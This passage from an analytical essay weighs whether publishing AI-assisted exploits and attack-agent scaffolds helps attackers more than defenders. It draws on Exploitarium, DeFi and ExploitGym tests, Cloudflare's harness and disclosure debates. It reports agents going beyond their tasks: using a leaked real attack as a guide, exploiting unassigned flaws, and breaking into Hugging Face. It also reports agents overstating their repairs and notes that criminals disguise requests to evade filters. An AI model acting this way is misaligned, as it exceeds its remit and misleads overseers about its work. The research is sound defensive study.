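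The third benefit is independence from the companies that control the strongest models. American companies supplied over 52% of the market in May 2026 and Chinese companies more than 35%, according to figures Happe and colleagues took from the model marketplace OpenRouter. Access can also depend on governments. The US government, for example, opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. Defenders in other countries have little say in these decisions. However, an open agent that runs on a closed model still depends on the model's owner. Independence also requires an open-weight model, which is usually weaker, and the hardware to run it. Criminals gain the same independence, as ARTEX's users did.

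### Exploitarium

In June 2026 a pseudonymous researcher called Bikini began publishing exploits in a GitHub archive named Exploitarium, without telling the affected projects. The security company LevelBlue's *Exploitarium* (2026) dates the first entries to 23 June and the archive's sudden fame to about 27 June. By 4 July the archive held 35 folders, 12 of them from Bikini's earlier repositories. They covered well-known software such as the Firefox browser, the VLC media player and the PostgreSQL database.

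Bikini had used coordinated disclosure before. They told Infosecurity Magazine that they chose against it this time because working exploits for current software draw people into the field, whereas exploits for patched flaws force beginners to install outdated programs to practise on. They also argued that publication speeds up patching and so limits attackers who might already know of the flaws. Bikini invited readers to report the flaws themselves and take the credit. A notice in the archive forbade malicious use, though Bikini admitted it wouldn't be enough to deter criminals.

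These reasons are weaker than the traditional ones. Bikini hadn't sent maintainers any reports, so none had been ignored. Publishing saves beginners the trouble of installing last month's version of a program, but that benefit is small compared with the risk to everyone who still runs that version.

Bikini used AI mainly to find the flaws. An OpenAI model fuzzed the programs with malformed input, inside a harness Bikini had built. Bikini reported no trouble with the model's safeguards, and told readers that a stronger model adds little when a person with a good harness checks the results. They said they had typed the exploits by hand, with AI help on one in a programming language they didn't know, and that AI had written the explanatory files. IT-Administrator's *Zero-Days im Dutzend* cautions that nobody has verified Bikini's account, but the contents of the archive fit it fairly well. LevelBlue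 classified 19 folders as memory errors and other low-level flaws, which fuzzing is good at finding. It classified another 13 as flaws in the logic of web applications, where a person usually has to decide what to look for.

Publication did prompt some repairs. Risky Bulletin's *Researcher drops giant cache of zero-day exploits* (2026) reported about a week later that several projects had learned of the exploits and begun work on patches. Nine flaws had received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known flaws, and the count soon reached 12. Infosecurity Magazine reported that maintainers had patched some of the flaws but did not list which ones. Private reports might have prompted the same repairs without showing attackers the flaws first. Defenders also used the code, as McKee would expect. Ethan Andrews, an analyst at the company Federal Signal, wrote 44 detection rules based on the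 archive. But he noted that security people had dismissed some entries as low-impact noise, and defenders had to work out which ones mattered while attackers could already read them all.

The most serious flaw was in libssh2, the same library as in the 2019 case, and Bikini did not contribute to its repair. Tristan Madani had reported it, and the maintainers accepted a patch on 12 June. Bikini's exploit appeared on 23 June, according to Xakep's *ИБ-исследователь публикует в Exploitarium эксплоиты для десятков 0-day-уязвимостей* (2026). Users were still exposed then because libssh2 had not yet issued a release containing the patch. The exploit was a proof of concept in the narrow sense. The Hacker News (2026) explains that it worked in a local test setup and that an attacker would have to adapt it to each program.

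Some press reports confused two flaws in Gitea, a program for hosting code, and so claimed that attackers were already using flaws from the archive. A brief in SC Media, relaying The Register, named a Gitea flaw that lets an attacker log in as someone else. Attackers exploited that flaw, but Ali Mustafa had found it independently, and the archive's only Gitea exploit is for a different flaw.

| Flaw | Who disclosed it | Exploit in the archive | Evidence of attacks |
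|---|---|---|---|
| libssh2 (CVE-2026-55200) | Madani; patch accepted 12 June | Yes, from 23 June | Andrews's claim |
| Gitea login (CVE-2026-20896) | Mustafa; fix released 21 June | None in LevelBlue's inventory | Sysdig recorded an attack in early July |
| Gitea job runner (CVE-2026-58053) | Bikini, without notice | Yes, from about 23 June | Possibly part of Andrews's claim |

The date of the Gitea login fix comes from Cyber Daily, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Gitea Flaw Under Active Exploitation, Researchers Warn* puts the first recorded attack 13 days after disclosure. Andrews's statement is the only evidence that attackers were exploiting the libssh2 flaw, and Xakep had seen no other evidence by 2 July. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-55200* (2026), a mid-November copy of the flaw's official record, still shows a rating from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for flaws with a proof of concept rather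 than active attacks. However, CISA had last updated its entry on 1 July, so the rating is weak evidence about later months.

None of these reports ties a confirmed attack to Exploitarium's code, but the release may still have done harm, since an attack through a library buried inside another program is easy to miss. An earlier release that year did help attackers. A researcher called Chaotic Eclipse published exploits for six flaws in Windows and its Defender antivirus program without warning Microsoft, and the security firm Huntress confirmed that attackers used at least three of them within days, according to Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure* (2026).

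The libssh2 record also gives some support to Culp's old complaint. In early November, more than four months after the exploit appeared, Red Hat listed seven of its products as fixed and eight as affected. Risky Bulletin nevertheless expects more releases like Bikini's, as researchers use AI tools to find more flaws than they care to report individually.

### Flaws nobody can fix and people who run no systems

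Full disclosure is meant to make somebody act, but vendors eventually stop repairing old versions of their software. *Exploited & Unpatchable* (2026), a list kept by a small commercial site, had 23 entries in September, each for a flaw that attackers were using in a discontinued version with no fix expected. The problem may be smaller than it looks, because the compilers had rejected about 88% of the candidates they checked, mostly because the vendor had quietly repaired the old version. Owners can replace the software, but this costs money and can take years, and a published exploit keeps working until they do.

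Weaknesses in language models can be worse, because there may be no newer version to move to. If Milanov and Khlaaf are right about prompt injection, publishing a complete attack pressures companies to fix a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. The full attack may still warn users, but a demonstration with the key parts removed could also do that.

Many of the people at risk from an attack have no system to patch. In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in Optimizely, a service for testing website designs, to plant malicious code in files belonging to 178 organisations. Hackaday reports that the code stole payment card numbers from visitors. The visitors couldn't have fixed Optimizely's software or tested its defences, however much anyone had published about the flaw.

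Attacks on anonymity, such as those on the published interviews, leave their victims with even fewer options. The defenders' argument applies in part, since an organisation could run a working deanonymisation tool on its transcripts before releasing them and remove the details that identify people. But the researchers could give the organisation the tool on request, without also giving it to anyone who wants to identify the people in transcripts that are already public.

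## How much of an attack comes from the researcher and how much from the model

If most of an attack agent's power comes from the model, publishing the scaffold is much like publishing a short prompt. It gives readers little they lack, because they may be able to rent or download the same model. If most of the power comes from the scaffold, publishing it gives readers a real capability, and the people who want purpose-built agents withheld have the stronger case.

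An agent's success can't always be divided neatly between the researcher and the model, because a scaffold may help one model more than another. Suppose researchers tried two models in two scaffolds on the same targets, with the following success rates, which are invented for illustration.

| | General scaffold | Purpose-built scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 40% |
| Strong model | 60% | 70% |

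The purpose-built scaffold adds 35 percentage points to the weak model but only 10 to the strong one. From the strong model alone, a researcher would conclude that the scaffold hardly mattered, and from the weak model alone, that it was most of the attack. Changing one part while holding the other fixed is informative, but the result may not carry over to other models or scaffolds.

### Twenty attacks on cryptocurrency services

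In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason kept the model the same and changed the help it received. They did the work for a16z crypto, which MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System* describes as a cryptocurrency fund run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so a16z crypto invests in the industry whose security it was testing.

Park and Gleason tested whether a non-expert with an off-the-shelf agent could carry out a price-manipulation attack. Some lending services on the Ethereum blockchain value a borrower's collateral using prices that a large trade can briefly distort, so an attacker who inflates the price can borrow more than the collateral is worth. Park and Gleason collected 20 past attacks of this kind and gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, the address of each target and some standard developer tools. They told it to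 find the price-manipulation flaw and write an exploit, and counted the exploit as a success if it made more than $100 on a private copy of the blockchain.

| Help given to the agent | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Tools, with a leak that exposed the original attack | 10 |
| Tools only | 2 |
| Tools and written procedures | 14 |

The leak came from a service that the agent used to read source code, which also listed later transactions. The agent looked up the real attacker's transactions there and used them as a guide. After Park and Gleason closed the leak, the success rate fell from 50% to 10%. They then had an AI analyse all 20 incidents, sorted the flaws into types, and turned the results into procedures and attack templates. With these, the same agent reached 70%.

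The procedures came from the same 20 incidents that Park and Gleason used for the test, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the researcher's contribution matters more than the model's. They reused the incidents to find out how much near-complete guidance could help, and they say that only further experiments could show whether the procedures work on other services. The gain on an unfamiliar target would probably be smaller.

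The procedures were also written instructions rather than new software. Any coding agent can read instructions, so a paper that prints good ones can transfer capability without releasing any code. But the incidents were public and an AI did the first analysis, so a motivated reader might have produced similar procedures. The 60-point gain measures how much the procedures helped the agent. It doesn't measure uplift, the effort that publication saves a reader, which depends on how long that reader would have taken to write the procedures.

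In every failed case, the agent correctly identified the flaw but missed a step of the attack or wrongly calculated that the attack would be unprofitable. Park and Gleason originally required a profit of $10,000, which made the agent give up more easily, even when the real attack had caused more than $1 million in damage. Lowering the threshold to $100 made it persist and succeed more often. A researcher's choice of profit threshold can therefore affect how capable the model appears.

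### Different scaffolds for the same model

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares whole scaffolds running the same model on 33 hacking exercises. The best single scaffold solved 15, and four scaffolds between them solved 17. A system that let different scaffolds exchange findings solved 19. The paper concludes that a combination works best, but four scaffolds also get four attempts at each exercise, so a fairer comparison would be with the best scaffold run four times. *BypassGym* (2026), which tests agents on evading the security software on individual computers, found that the better scaffold depended on the model.

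Programming tests provide larger samples, though repairing software is a different task from attacking it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran every combination of three open-weight models and three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. These shares depend on what the researchers chose to compare, since the choice among three models of similar ability can explain little of the variation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found that changing the scaffold had a small effect on success, between 0 and 8 percentage points for the same model, but some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Criminals who pay for a model by the token could attack many more targets with an economical scaffold, even if it never succeeded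 where a wasteful one failed.

Other researchers have found larger effects. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, in which switching scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

The age of the model may explain some of the disagreement. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results for several generations of Claude on a coding benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the newer Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some of the spread in the Opus scores may come from mixing two versions. As in the invented table, the scaffold mattered less for the better models. The University of Toronto worm fits this pattern too, since its small model failed rapidly until the researchers wrote a scaffold to guide it.

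A good scaffold can also make up for an older model. In the survey's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.6% in its best scaffold, while its successor, 3.7 Sonnet, scored 52.8% in a simpler one. An attacker who can't get the latest model may therefore gain a lot from a published scaffold.

### Cochise with newer models

The agent cochise allows the opposite comparison, because Happe and Cito tested it again after the models had improved. Happe and colleagues put the improvement at 16 to 25 times, and the agent's published results allow a rough check. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested cochise on a simulated company network with two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. The agent captured an average of 1.8 user accounts per two-hour run. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) used the same simulated network with two newer models.

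| Model | Accounts captured per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o | 0.9 | $17.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8 | $0.74 |

By these figures, cochise improved about 18-fold with Gemini and 42-fold with Claude, so the reported range probably comes from different runs or a different measure.

The newer models are clearly better, but not necessarily by a factor of 42, and not all of the gain came from them. The scaffold seems to have changed as well, since the 2025 version kept everything it learned in its plan, while the 2026 version has a separate component for findings and captured accounts. Counting accounts also exaggerates the improvement, because an agent that takes over a domain controller, the server that manages a network's logins, can copy all the credentials stored there at once. A clearer sign of improvement is that both newer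 models took over all three parts of the network in three of their five runs, whereas no run in 2025 captured more than three accounts.

Happe and Cito released the code. They argue that because the scaffold is minimal (630 lines), its offensive capability "stems from the underlying LLMs". They accept that readable code helps criminals too, but expect criminals to prefer ready-made tools, as ARTEX's users did.

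A result from Happe and Cito's own pilot runs complicates their argument. On the same network, they tried mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold made for programming. It managed an initial break-in but did not go on to compromise the network in several stages. They caution that they tried only one pairing of scaffold and model, at one point in time. Even so, a short scaffold can contribute a lot, so the number of lines is a poor measure of what it adds. They expect tasks to need less scaffolding as models improve, which would make their argument stronger for future models than for current ones.

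### Finding one flaw or most of them

Carlini found serious flaws in Linux with a short script that went through the code one file at a time. Cloudflare, which had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about its own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a general coding agent produced findings but did not cover a codebase properly. On a program of 100,000 lines, one session could usefully examine perhaps 0.1% of the places to look before the agent ran out of working memory and risked losing earlier findings.

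Cloudflare therefore built a harness with several stages. Some agents map the code, and around 50 others search it in parallel, each looking for one kind of flaw in a narrow area. Another agent tries to disprove each finding. Later stages merge duplicates and check whether an outsider could reach each flaw.

Both accounts can be true because Carlini and Cloudflare wanted different things. Cloudflare has to fix as many of its flaws as it can, while Carlini needed only a few striking examples. If a program has *k* flaws and a search finds each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the search will on average find a share *q* of them. The chance that it finds at least one is

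1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

A simple script can be inadequate for defence but still good enough for an attack. If a hypothetical system had 50 flaws and the script had a 5% chance of finding each, a defender using it would miss 95% of the flaws on average, but an attacker would have a 92% chance of finding at least one.

Carlini's script also gave the model a narrow task at each step, which Cloudflare found produces better findings. The script lacked the later stages, so Carlini had to check the results himself. Cloudflare's harness automates much of this checking. About 12,000 of its nearly 21,000 raw findings passed the first round of checks, according to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). Such a harness would mainly save an attacker time on false leads.

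Cloudflare's harness grew out of about 450 lines of instructions for an ordinary agent. A single run with these instructions found only about half the bugs that repeated runs found, and mostly the simpler ones. Cloudflare took about six weeks to turn the instructions into a system that covered 128 code repositories. In June 2026 it published the instructions and said it hoped to release the harness soon. But Cloudflare thinks the harness's value is mainly in its prompts, which still contain most of the original instructions. If so, it published the most valuable part first. That may be reasonable for a tool whose users need to check their own code, but it shows again that withholding software doesn't necessarily withhold the capability.

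Mythos Preview helped Cloudflare improve the harness. People with access to a strong model can therefore get help with the scaffold too, so they gain less from someone else's. An attacker with only a weak model gets less of this help, so a published scaffold is more useful to them.

Cloudflare also compared models in the same harness. Other leading models found many of the bugs that Mythos Preview found, but they tended to stop before combining several small flaws into a working attack. Cloudflare gives no counts, but the result is consistent with the cryptocurrency test, in which the agent always found the flaw but usually failed to exploit it without extra help.

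### A small model shown the right code

AISLE, an AI security company, has challenged the idea that finding such flaws takes a model like Mythos Preview. It claimed that small models found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's discoveries. AISLE had pointed the small models at the relevant code.

This is evidence that small models can recognise the flaw, but recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. A model that searches the whole system will also raise false alarms. Suppose the system has 10,000 sections of code, only one of which has a serious flaw, and a model always spots the flaw but wrongly reports 5% of the harmless sections. It would produce about 500 false alarms, and someone would have to check every report to find the real flaw. These figures are invented, but they show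 why a perfect score on the right passage is weak evidence of how well a model would do in a full search. A scaffold could reduce the problem by having a second model check each report, as Cloudflare's does.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write the exploit, and Anthropic's older models failed at that step in the company's own tests. AISLE's claim is a good reason to doubt that recognising flaws requires a restricted model, but it doesn't show that small models could carry out the whole attack.

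### Who "anyone" is

The case for publishing low-effort demonstrations depends on anyone being able to use the model. But in April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. An attack that took its author only a short prompt to such a model may still be impossible for nearly everyone who reads about it.

This protection is temporary. Happe and colleagues judge that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month, had comparable capabilities. A company that sells access to a model can still monitor its customers and refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can avoid those controls once an open-weight model is equally capable. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a gap of four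 to seven months on cyber tasks.

Part of that time may have passed before a demonstration appears. If *L* is the lag and *d* is the number of months between the closed model's release and publication, then the demonstration stays out of common reach for about

*L* − *d*

months. With a lag of four to seven months, a paper published three months after the model's release would have one to four months left. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026.

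Four months is not long for defenders, as the slow patching of BlueKeep showed, and in that case a fix already existed.

The estimates are averages over many tasks, so the lag could be longer for the hardest part of an attack, where Cloudflare found the clearest difference between models. The best open-weight models may also need expensive hardware. But a published scaffold could shorten the lag if it lets a weaker model do what previously took a stronger one. Researchers who use a restricted model can't assume that its restrictions make the scaffold safe to publish, because the code will still be available when open-weight models catch up.

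### The missing experiment

The comparisons suggest that scaffolds help most when the model is weak, the task is long or the user wants thorough coverage. Stronger models need less help, and their advantage seems clearest in turning a flaw into a working attack. This gives some support to the view that the model contributes most of an attack. It also gives some support to those who worry about purpose-built agents, because not all attackers use the strongest model. ARTEX's users mostly chose cheap models with few safeguards, and a scaffold may help those models a lot.

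None of these comparisons measures what a reader gains from publication. Without the published scaffold, a reader could still take a free general agent and ask a model to help improve it. Happe and colleagues advise testing every attack agent with at least two models, which would show how much the model matters but not how much better the agent is than this alternative.

A useful experiment would run a strong closed model and a cheap open-weight one in three scaffolds:

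- a general agent as its makers supply it
- the same agent after a moderately skilled person has spent two days improving it with a model's help, without seeing the paper
- the purpose-built scaffold that the researchers want to publish

The targets should have flaws that became public after the models' training ended and the researchers finished the scaffold, so that neither contains the answers. Every combination should get the same budget and several attempts, and the researchers should record costs as well as successes. If two days of work produced an agent about as good as the purpose-built one, withholding the scaffold would protect few people. If the purpose-built scaffold did much better, especially with the cheap model, publishing it would give attackers something they could not easily make.

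Researchers could do this privately before deciding what to release. Testing the three scaffolds on 20 targets, with five attempts at each, would take 300 runs per model. If each run lasted two hours and cost as much per hour as cochise did in 2026, the total would be about $1,000 with Gemini 3 Flash and $13,000 with Claude Opus 4.7, plus wages for the two days spent improving the general agent.

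## Whether published attacks help attackers more than defenders

An experiment like that would measure only what attackers gain. Defenders learn from the same publication, so a researcher also needs to know which side it helps more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not at first release in full because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics took their arguments from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them pointed out that software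 researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was taking several months.

### What decides the balance

Attackers gain nothing from knowledge they would have had anyway, whether by working it out or hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. Other attackers gain only if they can use the knowledge, which depends on whether they read research and how much work the publication leaves them to do. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to have done it themselves. Carlini's talk on his bug search was probably most useful to people in this zone.

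Who benefits from a published attack depends on what the researcher releases. Finished code mainly helps people with little skill, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. A new idea is more useful to experts, some of whom had nearly reached it. Trained model parameters mostly help people who can't afford to train their own model.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about possession and use. They also ask how many people will work on a solution once they hear of the attack, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it.

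Researchers often defend publishing an attack by saying that another team would soon have published it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, researchers can justify publishing a low-effort demonstration on the grounds that criminals could find the attack themselves, but not on the grounds that other researchers are about to publish it.

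Most of these factors favour publishing software flaws. The software's owners can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help, so publication does less harm. The case for publishing is weaker for locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

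Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that publishing AI research is more like publishing flaws in software than flaws in locks. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects cloned voices would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their models to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They offer no measurements, and they leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify a publication that makes misuse somewhat easier.

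Their warning fits the attacks on anonymous interviewees and forum users, who can't patch what they have already written. It fits an attack agent less well, because the agent breaks into computers through software flaws and careless settings, which the owners can fix. But they have to keep fixing them on every machine for as long as anyone runs the agent.

### Carlini's patchability rule

Two years before his search for Linux bugs, Carlini (2024) proposed a simpler test in *Why I attack*, based on how easily a system's owners can fix a flaw. The easier the fix, the longer a researcher should wait before going public. If nobody can fix the flaw, the researcher should publish at once, because waiting only lets more people rely on something broken. His extreme example is a break in a standard encryption method. A replacement would protect new messages, but anyone who had saved old encrypted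 messages could still read them.

He illustrates the rule with his own work.

| Attack | Who could fix it | What Carlini did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering other students' records in a university enrolment system | Nobody, since its builders had left | Kept it to himself for four years |
| Poisoning image datasets, for under $100 | The datasets' owners, by checking that images had not changed | Warned the owners, who added the checks, then published |
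| Stealing part of a model behind ChatGPT, for a few hundred dollars | OpenAI, by changing its interface | Warned OpenAI, which fixed it, then published |
| Extracting training data from ChatGPT | OpenAI, in the same way | Gave OpenAI 90 days, then published |
| Extracting training data from other models | Nobody, once a model is public | Usually published as soon as he found it |
| Removing the protection that Glaze adds to artists' pictures | Nobody, for pictures already online | Sent the makers a draft to check, then published without waiting for a fix |

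Carlini published the attacks on datasets and ChatGPT even though the owners had fixed the weaknesses, because he thought other people would otherwise build systems with the same problems. He also expected somebody to rediscover the model-stealing attack and keep it secret. Another team found it independently and published a week after he did.

Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, caused a public quarrel. It is for artists who don't want AI companies to train models on their work, and it makes small changes to a picture that are meant to spoil the training. Carlini and his co-authors showed that people could remove the changes without much difficulty. Carlini argues that anyone can download protected pictures now and train on them once such an attack appears, so each day of delay in publishing it puts more pictures at risk.

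By Carlini's account, Zhao said on a public Discord server with 15,000 members that Carlini did not care about improving security, and had said much the same the year before. Carlini had broken several earlier defences from Zhao's group. He admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles, but says he works hard to limit the damage. The quarrel over his motives doesn't settle whether artists were better off. An artist could reasonably prefer imperfect protection to none, and could object that the paper helped people who would not have worked out how to remove it themselves. Carlini would presumably reply that the attack is too simple for this to matter much.

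His argument does show that artists should hear quickly that Glaze can fail, but not that they need to know how. The rule covers when a researcher should publish but gives little guidance on how much to publish.

Another reason the rule gives no clear answer for an attack agent is that its two halves conflict. The owners can patch each flaw the agent finds, which is a reason to wait, but nobody can patch its ability to find the next one, which seems to be a reason to publish immediately. Carlini publishes unpatchable attacks early so that people can stop relying on a broken defence. But a company that learns of a new attack agent can't stop using its network, just as the students had to use the enrolment system whatever they knew about it. Carlini kept quiet in that case because the flaw was trivial to exploit, a fix would have taken a long time, and publication would not have reduced the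 harm. All three reasons could apply to an attack agent, although companies, unlike the students, can improve their defences.

### Public exploit code before AI agents

Statistics on ordinary software flaws give some idea of the effect of publishing exploits before attackers had AI agents. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., CERT/CC, 2020) found that only about 4% of flaws with CVE numbers had exploit code in public collections within a year. Publishing an exploit therefore singled a flaw out from thousands of others that attackers might have ignored.

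Around 2020, the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and Kenna Security, a company that helps organisations decide what to patch, studied 473 flaws that attackers were known to have used. Their study, part of a series of reports called *Prioritization to Prediction*, compared the dates of attacks with the dates on which organisations installed patches. Attackers gained a head start of several weeks when exploit code came out before a patch.

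The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues built the first version from about 25,000 flaws published between 2016 and 2018, of which attackers had used 3.7% within a year. Their model separated proof-of-concept code from weaponised code, which they defined as exploits included in attack toolkits such as Metasploit. With the other recorded features held equal, proof-of-concept code multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 4.5, and weaponised code by about 7.4. A flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation would therefore have roughly a 4% chance with proof-of-concept code and a 7% chance with weaponised code.

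The figures can't establish that even a rough exploit quadruples the danger. Researchers write exploits for easily reached flaws in popular software, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Some public exploits appear because attacks have already begun. Security companies often write detection rules from public code, so they are more likely to notice attacks on flaws with public exploits. Each of these would produce a correlation even if criminals never read a published exploit.

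A sudden change in attacks on a single flaw is better evidence. Crashes from BlueKeep rose on the day that Rapid7 published its module, which is too sudden a change for the popularity of Windows to explain. But one case isn't enough to estimate an average effect, and nobody can run an experiment that publishes exploits for a random half of all new flaws and counts the victims.

### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

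A proof of concept in the narrow sense used to leave an attacker with a lot of work. With BlueKeep, it took months to get from a crash to a public module that could control a machine, and even that module was unreliable. If a model can turn a crash into a working exploit in an hour, a published crash may be nearly as useful to an attacker as a finished exploit.

*ExploitGym* tests this step. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to run unauthorised code on the target, and must retrieve a secret from the target to prove that it succeeded. A second AI then checks whether the agent used the flaw it was given.

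The researchers first ran the tasks with standard defences switched off, such as the random placement of a program's parts in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Working exploits with defences off | Successes when repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
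| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The best model succeeded on about one task in six with the defences off, and on one in 20 with them on. These figures probably understate what a patient attacker could do, because each agent had a single attempt and Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after two hours. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each on average, or roughly $260 per working exploit, counting failures. That is cheap compared with a specialist's time, but an attacker facing normal defences would pay considerably more.

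Agents also exploited flaws other than the one they had been given. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them. Most often, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while examining the given one. A published crash can therefore lead attackers to flaws that its author never saw and that the patch doesn't fix.

All these tests ran with the companies' safety filters off. When the researchers restored OpenAI's filters, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before the agent took its first step. But the researchers used their ordinary prompts, whereas a criminal would try to disguise the request. OpenAI was itself running these tests on unfiltered models in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

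*ExploitGym* can't show how much the crash helped, because every agent received one. To measure that, the researchers would have to give some agents only the program, or only a vague description. The University of Illinois team made a similar comparison in 2024, testing its agent with and without the flaws' public descriptions. The large difference it found is the best controlled evidence that a description helps an agent, but the test was small and the model is now obsolete.

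### Attack and repair by the same models

Defenders can use the same models to write patches, so faster attacks need not leave them worse off. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) compared how well agents could exploit a flaw with how well they could repair it without breaking the program. Most such tests use flaws with published fixes, which a model may have seen in training, so Heldt and colleagues added five environments with no public solutions. Some of these were built on real flaws that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched.

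Repair scored higher than attack in two of the environments and lower in three. In one of the three, attacks averaged 0.60 out of 1 and repairs 0.08. Results also varied by model on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. An older OpenAI model did slightly better at repair than at attack, but that difference could be chance. The attack counts look much higher than those in *ExploitGym* because the agents only had to reproduce visible signs of an exploit.

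The repairs often failed under further attack. In a separate experiment, agents took turns attacking and defending a program, and the attacker could read the defender's patch. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result is not conclusive, because a round also counted as an attacker's win if the defender's own patch broke the program, and Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail. In 92 of 524 tests where the original exploit no longer worked, another one did. Agents were also overconfident. They reported 12 repairs to the nonpublic programs as complete, but nine of these earned less than full marks.

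This weakens McKee's claim that AI lets defenders keep up once an exploit is public. A model can produce a patch quickly, but someone still has to check that it works, and a maintainer under pressure may not. However, Heldt and colleagues chose environments in their own areas of expertise, and an attack score and a repair score don't measure quite the same thing. When they gave some agents hints about where in the code to look, repair scores rose in three of the five environments, but they did not set out to measure how publishing an exploit affects attackers or defenders.

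GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, averaged 0.59 on the nonpublic attack tasks, almost the same as Claude Opus 5. This matters for researchers who rely on companies to restrict their models, because an attacker whom Anthropic refuses may not lose much by using GLM-5.3 instead. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.1, produced only four exploits in *ExploitGym*, but the tests are too different to show how much the GLM models improved.

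### Exploits from patches and rumours

In 2026, practitioners reported much faster attacks than these tests suggest. The reports come from people who noticed something alarming, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two experiences of Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. In April he told an online shop about a flaw that let customers pay nothing, and learned that ten other people had reported it within six weeks. He then took a set of security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and used a language model to help build a working exploit in 30 minutes. The exploit could only make his test application stop responding, so it resembles the early BlueKeep crashes more than the later module. Anand has more than ten years' experience, so his result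 shows how fast an expert can now get from a patch to a crash. Other experts took about five days to do this for BlueKeep, though the two flaws may not have been equally hard to exploit.

A similar race had already taken place over a flaw in React in December 2025. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) records that a real public proof of concept appeared about 30 hours after the patch. Davidson, who had found the flaw, released his own several hours later, much as MalwareTech had waited for other people's crash code.

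Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks an attacker may not even need a patch. He shared a fix for discussion, and within about ten minutes his website received attempts to exploit that kind of flaw. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, takes this as a sign that automated programs are watching public code. Scanners send such probes to websites all the time, so some of the attempts may have been a coincidence.

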